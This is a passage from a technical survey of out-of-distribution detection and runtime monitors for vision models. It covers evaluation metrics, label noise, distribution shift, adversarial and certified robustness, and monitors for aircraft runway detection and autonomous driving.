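Both papers also give conditions under which detection is learnable. One is that OOD images clearly differ from ID images in both content and style, which the papers equate with far-OOD. When ID and OOD inputs don't overlap, detection with ordinary fully connected networks is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but the number of possible CIFAR-sized images has about 7,400 digits, so the result is little practical help. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work in every setting.

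Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, identify more precisely what makes far inputs easier. They relax the definition of learnability so that the number of examples needed may depend on the distributions. Even under this definition, detection is not always learnable when the ID and OOD distributions don't overlap, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. It becomes learnable if every OOD input is farther than some known distance $\tau$ from every possible ID input. The detector can then accept anything within $\tau$ of a training example. It never accepts an OOD input, because none is that close to an ID input, and its false-alarm rate falls as the training data fill the ID region.

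In the number example, let $\tau$ be 0.01. With 1,000 training examples drawn uniformly at random, nearly every new ID number lies within 0.01 of one of them. Image features have many dimensions, so covering their space this closely takes far more data. With ten independent features, each ranging from 0 to 1, steps of 0.01 divide the space into $10^{20}$ cells, and the training data would need examples throughout. Halving $\tau$ to detect nearer OOD inputs multiplies the number of cells by 1,024. Real features are correlated and fill much less of the space, but detecting nearer OOD inputs still requires more data.

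The guarantee also requires $\tau$ to be right for unseen OOD inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri cite ImageNet and ImageNet-O as a benchmark with this kind of separation, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found known ImageNet objects in a fifth of the ImageNet-O images they checked.

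## Wrong predictions, changed conditions and adversarial inputs

The acceptance test in the previous section uses OOD images of new classes. A dog classifier could pass it and still label a husky as a malamute, reject a husky because of fog, or accept a wolf photograph that someone has slightly altered.

### Wrong predictions on familiar images

The harm usually comes from acting on a wrong label, whatever kind of image produced it. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, therefore argue that researchers should judge a runtime monitor by how well it rejects wrong predictions. They call an input out-of-model-scope (OMS) if the classifier gets it wrong. If $f(x)$ is the classifier's label and $\Omega(x)$ the true one, the model's scope is

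$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

and a perfect monitor accepts exactly the inputs in $D_f$. The scope belongs to one particular network, because retraining changes which images it gets wrong. Whether an input is OOD depends only on the task and the training data.

Even a perfect OOD detector therefore accepts ID images that the classifier mislabels. If fog counts as OOD, it also rejects a photo of a dog in fog that the classifier labels correctly. Rejecting an image from a new class never discards a correct prediction, since no known label is right for it.

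Guérin and colleagues also object that OOD has no clear boundary. They brightened the CIFAR-10 test images, and a ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at two, three and four times the brightness. Any cut-off along this scale is arbitrary, but each prediction is still either right or wrong. Some ambiguity remains under OMS, because they ask whether one of the most washed-out images still shows a dog, and a prediction for that image can't be marked right or wrong without an answer.

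Their experiments pair each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN with nine OOD sets: three of new classes, three of altered images (brightness, blur and pixelation) and three of adversarial attacks. With two network designs, this gives 54 combinations. They first simulated a perfect OOD detector by giving it the true ID and OOD labels. It caught a median of less than 93% of wrong predictions on new classes, and did worse on altered images and adversarial attacks.

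A perfect OOD detector still misses every error the classifier makes on ID images. If a test has equal numbers of ID and OOD images and the classifier gets 8% of the ID images wrong, the detector catches 100 of every 108 errors, or 93%, counting every OOD image as an error. The share could be far smaller in use. If one input in 1,000 is OOD and the classifier is wrong on 5% of ID inputs, 100,000 inputs include 100 OOD inputs and 4,995 ID errors, so the detector catches 2% of the errors.

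Even a perfect out-of-distribution detector can miss wrong predictions and reject correct ones. Given 10,000 original images and 10,000 at three times the brightness, it rejects all the brightened ones. This catches 4,480 errors but also discards 5,520 correct predictions, and the detector misses 630 errors among the originals.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors and found that they ranked differently on detecting OOD inputs than on detecting wrong predictions. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the training features, caught the largest share of wrong predictions but not the largest share of OOD inputs. The other five monitors used the threshold with the best F1, so the comparison shows how each performed at one threshold, not across all thresholds.

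They also suggest building the boxes only from correctly classified training images, which takes little extra work. The ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and many of these lay far from the rest of their class. One such image can stretch a box over a large empty region. Leaving out the misclassified images raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of rejections that were justified stayed at about 68%.

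### Reasons to keep a separate OOD test

A system should sometimes reject an input even when it labels it correctly. For example, a driving system that isn't approved for snow should reject snowy scenes even if it recognises every car in them, because its safety case doesn't cover snow.

The right response to an error can also depend on its cause. In plankton monitoring, a new species should go to a biologist who can name it, while repeated confusion between two known species calls for a better classifier. If a monitor rejects both without distinguishing them, someone else has to find the cause of each rejection.

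Like the overall error rate, a combined count of errors can hide a complete failure on rare OOD inputs. In the example above, a monitor that catches every ID error but accepts every OOD input catches 98% of all errors. An engineer can avoid this by separately measuring the share of wrong predictions the monitor accepts for familiar images, near inputs and far inputs.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) accepts that an outlier label is appropriate for problems such as anomaly detection, where there may be no classification task. But most papers on OOD detection involve a classifier and state that their purpose is to prevent its errors. Jaeger and colleagues think such papers should test whether their methods prevent those errors.

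### Risk-coverage curves

Some detection methods change the classifier, which complicates testing how well they detect its errors. The AUROC for separating right predictions from wrong ones can improve because the new classifier makes additional mistakes that are easy to spot.

Jaeger and colleagues recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), a measure that accounts for both the classifier and the score. Coverage is the share of inputs the system accepts, and risk is the share of accepted inputs it gets wrong. The curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold drops from its highest value and the system accepts one more image at a time. AURC is the average risk over all thresholds, so lower is better.

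Suppose a test has five images, ranked from highest score to lowest. Score A ranks the classifier's two errors third and fifth, while score B ranks them fourth and fifth. A more accurate classifier, C, makes only one error, which its score ranks fourth.

| Images accepted | Risk with A | Risk with B | Risk with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
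| 5 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Average (AURC) | 19.7% | 13% | 9% |

B ranks its errors perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, while C's AUROC is only 0.75. C still has the lower AURC because it makes fewer errors.

The same reversal occurred in a real comparison of ConfidNet and Monte Carlo dropout. ConfidNet trains an extra network to predict whether the classifier is right. Monte Carlo dropout runs the classifier many times (50 in this study) with random parts switched off and averages the softmax probabilities. ConfidNet separated right from wrong predictions better, but dropout made the classifier more accurate and had the better AURC on CIFAR-100, at 6.7% against ConfidNet's 7.3%.

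AURC's average includes thresholds that nobody would use, such as those that reject nearly every input. An engineer with a fixed threshold needs the risk and coverage at that threshold, and Jaeger and colleagues note that some applications require these values.

One study compared scores from several research fields on familiar test images, corrupted images, unfamiliar varieties of known classes, and new classes. None of the published methods beat softmax scores across the whole range. The table gives the AURC for two scores on a Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-100. For the second row, the classifier learned broad groups of classes and was tested on a member of each group that was absent from training.

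| Test images | Top softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar classes | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| New members of known groups | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers from SVHN | 45.6% | 47.0% |

The values in the new-class rows are much higher because every OOD image counts as an error. Jaeger and colleagues removed misclassified ID images for these rows so that the result reflects only the new classes.

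They conclude that OOD scores do best on far new classes and lose their advantage on near ones. These figures are more mixed, with the Mahalanobis distance ahead on CIFAR-10 and behind on house numbers. On wildlife camera photographs, the Mahalanobis distance did worse than softmax on both unfamiliar species (36.0% against 26.7%) and familiar ones (18.8% against 8.6%). Choosing a monitor only for its OOD results can therefore let more ordinary errors reach the user.

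Rounding also makes softmax confidence look worse than it is in some comparisons. The usual 32-bit arithmetic rounds a top probability extremely close to 1 to exactly 1. With two classes, this happens when their logits differ by about 17 or more. Images above that point all get the same score, so they can't be ranked against each other. On a Vision Transformer trained on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC for detecting wrong predictions from 0.859 to 0.949. Jaeger and colleagues recommend either using higher precision or dividing the logits by a temperature before softmax.

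### Wrong labels in the training data

Errors on familiar images become more common when the training labels are wrong. In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund tested 20 post-hoc detectors on 396 classifiers, many of them trained on faulty labels. Some of these labels came from human annotators, and others were artificial, with the same overall error rate.

For CIFAR-10, a majority vote among three annotators per image left about 9% of the labels wrong. These errors lowered the median AUROC for OOD detection by more than 0.05. The best AUROC fell from 0.913 with clean labels to 0.852 when detecting with the top softmax probability, and from 0.936 to 0.901 with the nearest-neighbour score.

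The decline is easier to understand if the AUROC is split between ID images that the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. If $a$ is the classifier's accuracy,

$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{right}} + (1 - a) \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$$

Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.95 for correctly classified ID images against OOD images, and 0.50 for misclassified ID images against the same OOD images. If the classifier is 95% accurate, the overall AUROC is 0.93. If it is 60% accurate, the overall AUROC is 0.77, although the AUROC for each group is unchanged.

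Softmax gives similar numbers. Across the experiments, its median AUROC for separating misclassified ID images from OOD images was about 0.5, which is no better than chance. Only four of the 20 detectors reached a median of 0.6. They included the Mahalanobis distance, ViM and GRAM, which compares correlations between features at several depths of the network.

This finding explains why more accurate classifiers often seem better at OOD detection. They have fewer misclassified ID images to confuse with OOD images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that a classifier's accuracy had little or no relation to how well a detector separated misclassified ID images from OOD images.

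Softmax's inability to separate the two groups does no harm in a monitor that is supposed to reject wrong predictions, because both groups should get low scores. It is a defect if the system has to send images of new species to a biologist and blurred images of known species back to the camera operator.

At the same error rate, labels changed uniformly at random usually harmed detection more than real human mistakes. Annotators tend to confuse particular classes or mislabel unclear pictures, so the network can learn to give those lower confidence and keep its confidence high on the rest. Random errors lower its confidence across all classes and kinds of picture.

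Stopping training early, at the point of best validation accuracy, improved almost all the detectors. The Mahalanobis scores worked better with class averages computed from the large, mislabelled training set than with averages from a small, clean validation set.

Even with ImageNet pretraining, detection of new bird species and aircraft models got worse when training labels were wrong or when the new classes looked more like the known ones. An engineer who sets a threshold using one classifier and later retrains it on less accurate labels should therefore test the threshold again.

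### Known classes in changed conditions

A classifier may correctly recognise a dog in fog while its detector rejects the image as out-of-distribution, because the threshold was set using clear images and fog shifts the detector's scores.

In the bell-curve example, suppose fog lowers the scores of known classes by one standard deviation. With the 5% threshold of −1.645, the detector rejects 26% of foggy ID images instead of 5%. If the scores drop by two standard deviations, the detector rejects 64%.

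The engineer can lower the threshold to −2.645, which brings false alarms in fog back to 5%, but then more new classes get through:

| Threshold | Clear ID images rejected | Foggy ID images rejected | Near-OOD images accepted | Far-OOD images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.645 | 5% | 26% | 74% | 1% |
| −2.645 | 0.4% | 5% | 95% | 9% |

The lower threshold still catches most far inputs, but it makes the detector almost useless for near ones. In this example, foggy dogs and clear wolves have the same distribution of scores, so no threshold could separate them.

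A separate threshold for fog would work better if the system knows the weather and fog lowers the scores of new and familiar classes by the same amount. With a threshold of −2.645, the system would then reject 5% of foggy dogs and accept 74% of foggy wolves, the same error rates as in clear weather. But the engineer has to measure both groups in fog, because their scores may shift by different amounts. Some changes can even raise scores, as noise did for the untrained networks in *ImageNet-OOD*.

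OpenOOD v1.5 includes a full-spectrum test, which counts covariate-shifted images of known classes as ID. For ImageNet-1K, it keeps the same OOD images and adds three collections to the ordinary ID test images. ImageNet-C contains corrupted photographs, ImageNet-R shows known classes in other styles, and ImageNet-V2 is a newly collected test set that differs slightly from the original.

Zhang and colleagues report that, for classifiers based on a ResNet-50, adding the shifted images lowered most detectors' near-OOD AUROC by more than ten points out of 100. SHE compares an image's features with the average for its predicted class. MOS groups the known classes and uses the groups for both classification and detection.

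| Detector | Near-OOD, standard | Near-OOD, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.760 | 0.608 |
| SHE | 0.738 | 0.612 |
| MOS | 0.729 | 0.662 |
| SHE with AugMix training | not given | 0.697 |

The softmax score's far-OOD AUROC also fell, from 0.852 to 0.723. MOS had a lower near-OOD AUROC than softmax in the standard test but a higher one in the full-spectrum test. The detector with the best standard result may therefore be a poor choice for a camera that must work in all weather. AugMix, the training method that blends altered copies of each image, had the best near-OOD result with SHE but didn't improve SHE's far-OOD result.

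The combined ID set has about 45,000 ordinary images and 50,000 shifted ones, so the softmax figures imply a near-OOD AUROC of about 0.47 for the shifted images alone. Softmax therefore ranks a shifted image of a known class below a near-OOD image slightly more often than above it.

But many of those low scores are warranted. The classifier's accuracy is 76% on ordinary images and 54% on the combined set, which implies about 35% on the shifted images. Full-spectrum testing counts every rejected shifted image as a false alarm, even if the classifier would have misclassified it, while an OMS test counts rejecting a misclassified image as a success.

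Zhang and colleagues defend the full-spectrum view by pointing out that a person wouldn't call a blurred dog an unknown object. Like Yang and colleagues, they also object that rejecting such images wastes the classifier's ability to generalise, but this objection applies only to images the classifier gets right. To separate the two cases, an engineer can report false alarms in fog separately for right and wrong predictions. The detector or threshold needs improving if correctly classified foggy dogs are rejected, and the classifier needs improving if it mislabels them.

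Larger pretrained models can help with both. In Zhang and colleagues' full-spectrum tests, DINOv2 kept its advantage on near and far inputs, and CLIP kept its advantage on far ones.

### Small deliberate changes

Adversarial changes to an image are often too slight for a person to notice, but they can make a detector accept a wolf or reject a husky. If the detector accepts the wolf, the system returns a wrong label, while rejecting huskies can make the system unusable even though each rejection looks cautious. Zhang and colleagues also warn that adding a detector gives attackers another component to target.

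*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) reports an attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with outlier exposure. The attack could change each pixel value in an OOD image by at most 1% of its full range. It reduced the AUROC from 0.924 to 0.110 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.976 to 0.037 on house numbers. An image far from the training data, such as a house number, can therefore be as easy to disguise as a near one, and a good result on unaltered far images is little evidence of resistance to attack.

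Failed attacks are also weak evidence of safety, because a stronger attack may succeed. ACET, a defence that trains on altered outliers, kept an AUROC of 0.745 on CIFAR-100 in the same study. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, retrained it with a different network and different outliers, and its AUROC fell to 0.04 when they attacked it again.

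### Certified detection

A certified defence relies on a proof instead of a search for attacks. For a given OOD image, it calculates an upper limit on the classifier's confidence that holds for any change an attacker makes within a stated size.

Bitterwolf and colleagues calculate the limit with interval bound propagation, which passes a range of values through the network instead of a single image. Suppose two pixels have values 0.50 and 0.40, and each may change by 0.01. The first lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and the second between 0.39 and 0.41. If a neuron computes twice the first minus the second, its normal value is 0.60. It can rise to $2 \times 0.51 - 0.39 = 0.63$ or fall to $2 \times 0.49 - 0.41 = 0.57$. The next layer starts from this range, and the last layer gives an upper limit on the top softmax probability.

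The limit is always valid but can be too loose. For example, if two neurons both copy the first pixel, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent and allows any difference from −0.02 to 0.02. Such errors accumulate over many layers, so the method works best with fairly shallow networks.

Their training method, GOOD, lowers this limit for a large collection of outliers while the network learns its ordinary task. For one CIFAR-100 photograph of a chimpanzee, it guarantees that no allowed change can raise the CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence above 22.7%, where the minimum possible with ten classes is 10%.

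The guarantee reduces performance on unaltered near images. These are AUROCs for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100:

| Training | Unaltered images | Under the attacks tried | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 0.924 | 0.110 | 0 |
| GOOD on the easiest 80% of outliers | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| GOOD on all outliers | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |

The true worst case lies between the last two columns. Applying GOOD to every outlier gives the best guarantee, but the detector then does worse on unaltered images than an ordinary classifier, whose AUROC is 0.843. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute this to outliers that show known classes, which lower the network's confidence on ID images. Leaving the hardest 20% of outliers out of the worst-case training reduces the problem.

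Much less is lost when the two distributions clearly differ. With house numbers as the ID data, GOOD guarantees an AUROC of 0.973 on CIFAR-100, even with pixel changes three times as large.

Meinke and colleagues avoid most of the cost by dividing the work between two networks. In their system, ProoD, an ordinary classifier names the object, while a small certified network estimates the probability $q(x)$ that the image is ID. For $K$ classes, the final probability of class $k$ is

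$$p_k(x) = q(x)\, c_k(x) + \frac{1 - q(x)}{K}$$

where $c_k(x)$ is the classifier's own probability. If the small network is sure that the image is OOD, $q(x)$ is near 0 and every class gets about $1/K$, however confident the classifier is. Since $c_k(x)$ can't exceed 1, a limit $\bar q$ on $q$ over all allowed changes also limits the final confidence:

$$\max_k p_k \le \frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar q + \frac{1}{K}$$

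With ten classes and $\bar q = 0.2$, no allowed change can raise the confidence above 28%. The proof covers only the small network, so the classifier can be as deep as needed.

The table compares ProoD with outlier exposure, again with changes of up to 1% per pixel value. The animal classifier sorts ImageNet images into nine broad kinds of animal.

| ID data | OOD data | Outlier exposure, unaltered | ProoD, unaltered | ProoD, guaranteed |
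|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 (near) | 0.774 | 0.766 | 0.173 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers (far) | 0.923 | 0.915 | 0.197 |
| Animals | Flowers | 0.969 | 0.969 | 0.575 |
| Animals | Aircraft | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.674 |

ProoD loses almost no detection performance on unaltered images, and its accuracy on CIFAR-100 is nearly unchanged, at 77.2%. It improves on outlier exposure, which guarantees nothing, but its guaranteed AUROC of 0.173 is too low to justify trusting the detector under attack. Flowers are harder to certify than aircraft, which Meinke and colleagues attribute to the resemblance between flower images and pictures of insects on flowers.

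ProoD also corrects the tendency of ReLU networks to become more confident far from the training data. The features in the small network's last hidden layer can't be negative, and the network's design forces every weight on them to be negative. As an input moves farther from the training data and these features grow, $q(x)$ therefore falls towards 0 and each class's probability approaches $1/K$. The proof requires at least one of the features to keep growing, which held in every case that Meinke and colleagues checked.

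Both methods guard only against OOD images being altered to pass as familiar ones. They don't stop an attacker from making the system reject a husky or call it a beagle. The certificates also cover only changes up to the stated size around each tested image, so they don't cover a sticker that changes a few pixels completely.

Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, certify detection for any network design without extra training and report high certified robustness on ID images. Their certificate limits the combined size of all pixel changes (the square root of the sum of their squares), while ProoD's limits the largest single change, so the two are hard to compare. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR image by 0.01 gives a combined change of about 0.55, so a certificate of the first kind would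 need at least that radius to cover everything ProoD's does.

A guaranteed AUROC also doesn't ensure a useful miss rate at a fixed threshold. Suppose the certified upper limit on confidence for every OOD image equals the median confidence of the ID images. The guaranteed AUROC is then 0.5, but a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images lies below that median, so every OOD image could pass without violating the certificate. Meinke and colleagues found that neither ProoD nor any other method available to them could guarantee a meaningful limit on the miss rate under attack at this 95% threshold.

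## Monitors in aviation, driving and medical imaging

The detectors described so far mostly score images that should have one label. Cameras on aircraft and cars usually feed object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find and label it, or segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. A monitor can score the whole image, each box or each pixel, and this choice determines which errors it can catch.

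### Unknown objects that get no box

Scoring boxes is the method closest to image classification. An object detector typically produces about a thousand candidate boxes, discards those below a confidence threshold and removes duplicates. Each remaining box has its own logits and, in most designs, its own features, so an engineer can compute its energy or Mahalanobis distance much as for a whole image. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) adapted a range of post-hoc scores to three kinds of object detector in this way.

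The monitor scores only the boxes that the network draws. If a network trained to detect cows draws no box around a camel, the monitor can't flag it. The usual benchmark doesn't count this failure, because it calculates AUROC and FPR95 only from the boxes. In one of its tests, 59% of the images had no boxes. If a network draws boxes around 40 of 100 unknown objects and the monitor rejects 38 of them, the miss rate is 5% of the boxed objects, although the network has overlooked the other 60.

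Montoya and colleagues removed test images that contained known objects, often people or dining tables, and sorted the rest by distance. For networks trained on Pascal VOC, which has 20 everyday classes, the near set includes foxes, zebras and laptops. For networks trained on BDD100K, a collection of road scenes, all the test images were so different that the researchers called them "farther". They then counted how many of the labelled unknown objects each system found.

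Systems identified about 14% of the near objects as unknown. In the farther sets, this fell to about 3% with scores that use the logits and about 9% with scores that use only features. Systems also mislabeled near objects as a known class more often, while they tended to draw no box around far objects. AUROC and FPR95 did not differ clearly between the sets.

Distance may not explain the whole drop, because the networks trained on road scenes were also less accurate on their own familiar data. The counts also depend on complete labels, but some unknown objects in the test images are unlabeled.

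### Three monitors for runway detection

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They placed three monitors around it in series, and an image has to pass all three before the system uses the detector's result.

The first monitor checks the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the system is meant to work. Dario and colleagues report that 2024 guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines these conditions by factors such as environment, geography and time of day, and that the agency stresses the need for OOD monitoring. Their own ODD requires a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, clear daylight without fog or rain, and an aircraft inside a landing cone. The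 cone extends from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles along the approach and limits the aircraft's path angles, roll, pitch and yaw.

The ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the cone, using data that satellite navigation and motion sensors could supply. It doesn't check the weather, because the dataset has no weather information.

The second monitor looks for OOD images using four simple properties: brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. Dario and colleagues fitted a curve to each property's distribution in the training images and set limits at an extreme quantile, such as 1%. The monitor rejects an image if any property falls outside its limits.

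The third monitor is for out-of-model-scope (OMS) inputs, meaning inputs the network gets wrong. It runs after the network and, like Outside-the-Box, compares the logits for each detected runway with boxes drawn around the logits of correct training detections. Dario and colleagues reserve the term "OOD monitor" for methods that examine only the input. By their definition, the softmax, Mahalanobis and ViM scores are all OMS monitors.

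They trained and validated the network on 7,868 synthetic images from 27 runways, after removing the 36% of the original images that lay outside the landing cone. The nominal test set has 2,212 images from 79 other runways, with one runway per image. A predicted box counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is at least 0.7. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. An image counts as wrong if the network misses a runway or detects a false one.

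For $n$ images, the three metrics are

$$\text{safety gain} = \frac{\text{wrong and rejected}}{n}, \quad \text{residual hazard} = \frac{\text{wrong and accepted}}{n}, \quad \text{availability cost} = \frac{\text{right and rejected}}{n}$$

All three are shares of the whole test set, whereas the miss rate is a share of the wrong predictions and the false-alarm rate is a share of the right ones. The last column below can be calculated from the others.

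| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors catch 48% of the errors but also reject 39% of the correct results. The residual hazard falls by almost half, mainly because the system uses fewer images. Rejecting the same number at random would have reduced the hazard to 12.0%. Among the images the system still accepts, the error rate falls only from 20.2% to 17.7%.

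The OOD monitor rejects 19% of the test images. With four properties and a 1% limit at each end, it should reject at most 8% of images like those in training. The test runways probably look different from the few in the training set, so the quantiles no longer give the intended false-alarm rate.

About half of the loss in availability comes from the ODD monitor and is required by the specification. This monitor rejects only images from outside the landing cone, where the system isn't supposed to operate, even if the network finds the runway. The other two monitors add 15.2 percentage points to the loss by rejecting about a quarter of the correct results from inside the cone. Better monitors could reduce this second part.

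Dario and colleagues then altered the test images with fog, noise, brightness and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. The altered images kept their position data, so the ODD monitor couldn't detect the change. These are the results for fog and noise:

| Change | Hazard without a monitor | Hazard with OOD monitor | Availability cost of OOD monitor | Hazard with OMS monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
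| Light fog | 24.2% | 15.3% | 31.1% | 19.2% |
| Medium fog | 26.1% | 6.2% | 58.7% | 20.4% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 21.3% |
| Light noise | 31.9% | 0% | 67.9% | 28.0% |
| Medium noise | 60.0% | 0% | 40.0% | 56.3% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 0% | 18.4% | 76.9% |

The OOD monitor eliminates the hazard from noise by rejecting practically every noisy image. As the noise gets stronger, it discards fewer correct results, but only because the network produces fewer. The OMS monitor is much less useful here. In heavy noise it catches about one error in seventeen, which supports running a simple input check first.

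The input check also has gaps. With medium "frosted" blur, the network was wrong on 38.6% of images, but the OOD monitor rejected 19.4% of these images, about the same share as for unaltered ones. The four properties apparently don't capture this kind of blur.

Dario and colleagues consider high rejection rates acceptable for such unusual images, especially those with fog, which their operating domain excludes. However, they judge the availability achieved with these monitors too low for deployment in safety-critical systems.

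Every test image contains a runway, so the experiment doesn't show whether the monitors would reject a near-OOD scene, such as a motorway that looks like a runway.

### Road scenes

In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) scored whole images with a monitor that is independent of the driving network. A frozen pretrained model turns each image into features, and a second model estimates how common such features are in Cityscapes, a collection of urban street scenes. The best combination paired Grounding DINO, which is pretrained on images and text, with a normalizing flow, a network that learns a probability density.

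The benchmark has no near and far labels, but its test sets differ in similar ways. Lost and Found shows real hazards on roads that resemble those in Cityscapes, which makes it the nearest to a near-OOD set. The Indian Driving Dataset changes the objects, the streets and the weather together. The table gives miss rates at 5% false alarms for the best combination:

| Test images | Miss rate |
|---|---|
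| Real road hazards in familiar surroundings | 16% |
| Objects inserted by an image generator | 2% |
| Light synthetic fog | 36% |
| Heavy synthetic fog | 0% |
| Real rain | 35% |
| Synthetic raindrops on the lens | 0% |
| Indian roads | 0% |

Subtle changes are harder to detect than strong ones, and artificial rain is a poor substitute for real rain. The figures are somewhat optimistic because Keser and colleagues chose which models to report based on their results on these tests.

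Scores from image classification worked poorly here. On the road hazards, the energy score of a segmentation network had an AUROC of 0.50 and the nearest-neighbour score 0.68, compared with 0.95 for the best combination. A score for the whole image may miss small obstacles, but that can't be the only problem, because the energy score did no better on heavy fog, which affects the whole image.

Keser and colleagues also tested whether rejecting unfamiliar images makes the remaining results more accurate. They applied segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes to the Indian images and kept only those the monitor scored highest. They measured accuracy by mean IoU, the overlap between the predicted and true pixels of each class, averaged over the classes. With a ResNet-50, mean IoU rose from 43.6% on all the images to 46.9% on the highest-scoring half and 49.4% on the highest-scoring quarter,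 a gain of less than six points from rejecting three quarters of the images.

A threshold set on Cityscapes would have been even stricter. The 0% miss rate in the table means that, at a 5% false alarm rate, the monitor rejects practically every Indian image. These rejections are correct, since the images are unfamiliar, but they don't help the car drive in India.

A monitor that scores pixels can reject part of a scene and keep the rest. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) reviews methods that find road obstacles this way. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2024) uses pixel scores to reject likely errors. Each pixel's score is the Mahalanobis distance of the network's class probabilities from those of correctly labelled training pixels of the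 predicted class. Lowering the largest accepted distance reduces both coverage, the share of pixels that keep a label, and risk, defined as 1 minus the intersection over union (IoU).

They report that most methods in ISO 26262, the established functional safety standard for road vehicles, don't suit the development of neural networks. This was part of the reason for ISO 21448, which covers the safety of the intended functionality. They also mention ISO/PAS 8800, which was then forthcoming. To show how a safety requirement could determine a threshold, they assume a maximum risk of 15% and a minimum coverage of 50%. The engineer would choose the threshold that gives the highest coverage while keeping the risk within its limit. Both numbers are illustrative and apply to the network alone, since the full perception system would need stricter ones.

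The three networks had IoUs of 80% to 83% on Cityscapes, so the risk is 17% to 20% before any rejection. Each network would have to reject some pixels even on familiar roads. Rejecting distant pixels substantially reduced the risk on unfamiliar datasets as well, but also lowered coverage.

As with the rare liver lesions, an overall limit doesn't protect small classes. A monitor could reject every pedestrian and still meet the coverage requirement, so an engineer would need separate limits for pedestrians and for the road directly ahead.

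### False alarms at 30 frames a second

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 1.5 false alarms a second, or 5,400 an hour. Reducing that to one an hour would require a rate of about 0.0009% per frame. By the rule of thumb for calibration given earlier, setting a threshold that achieves this rate to within a tenth takes about 11 million independent images.

The system can instead wait for several rejected frames in a row before it raises an alarm. The table applies this rule to the bell-curve example, where the monitor rejects 26% of near-OOD frames and 99% of far-OOD frames. The calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent.

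| Rejected frames needed in a row | False alarms per hour | Average time to detect a far input | Average time to detect a near input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,400 | 0.03 seconds | 0.13 seconds |
| 3 | 13 | 0.10 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.17 seconds | 38 seconds |

Waiting for five frames almost eliminates false alarms and barely delays the detection of far inputs. A car moving at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) travels 5 metres during the 0.17-second delay for far inputs. It travels more than a kilometre during the 38-second delay for near inputs, so the filter makes the monitor useless against them. Cheng and colleagues discuss a perception system that runs at ten frames a second, where each delay would be three times as long.

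Real frames aren't independent, which weakens the filter. If all the frames in each second got the same score, 5% of seconds would contain false alarms, and every rule in the table would produce about 180 bursts of false alarms an hour. A filter removes brief false alarms, such as those caused by a reflection in one frame, but not those caused by a bridge or a shadow that looks strange for several seconds. Engineers therefore have to measure alarms per hour on recorded drives.

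Comparing frames can also reveal objects that an object detector has missed. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes a system that tracks each detected object and flags a possible miss if the detector doesn't find it in later frames. The system could notice a cyclist the detector loses for a few frames, but not an unknown animal the detector never found.

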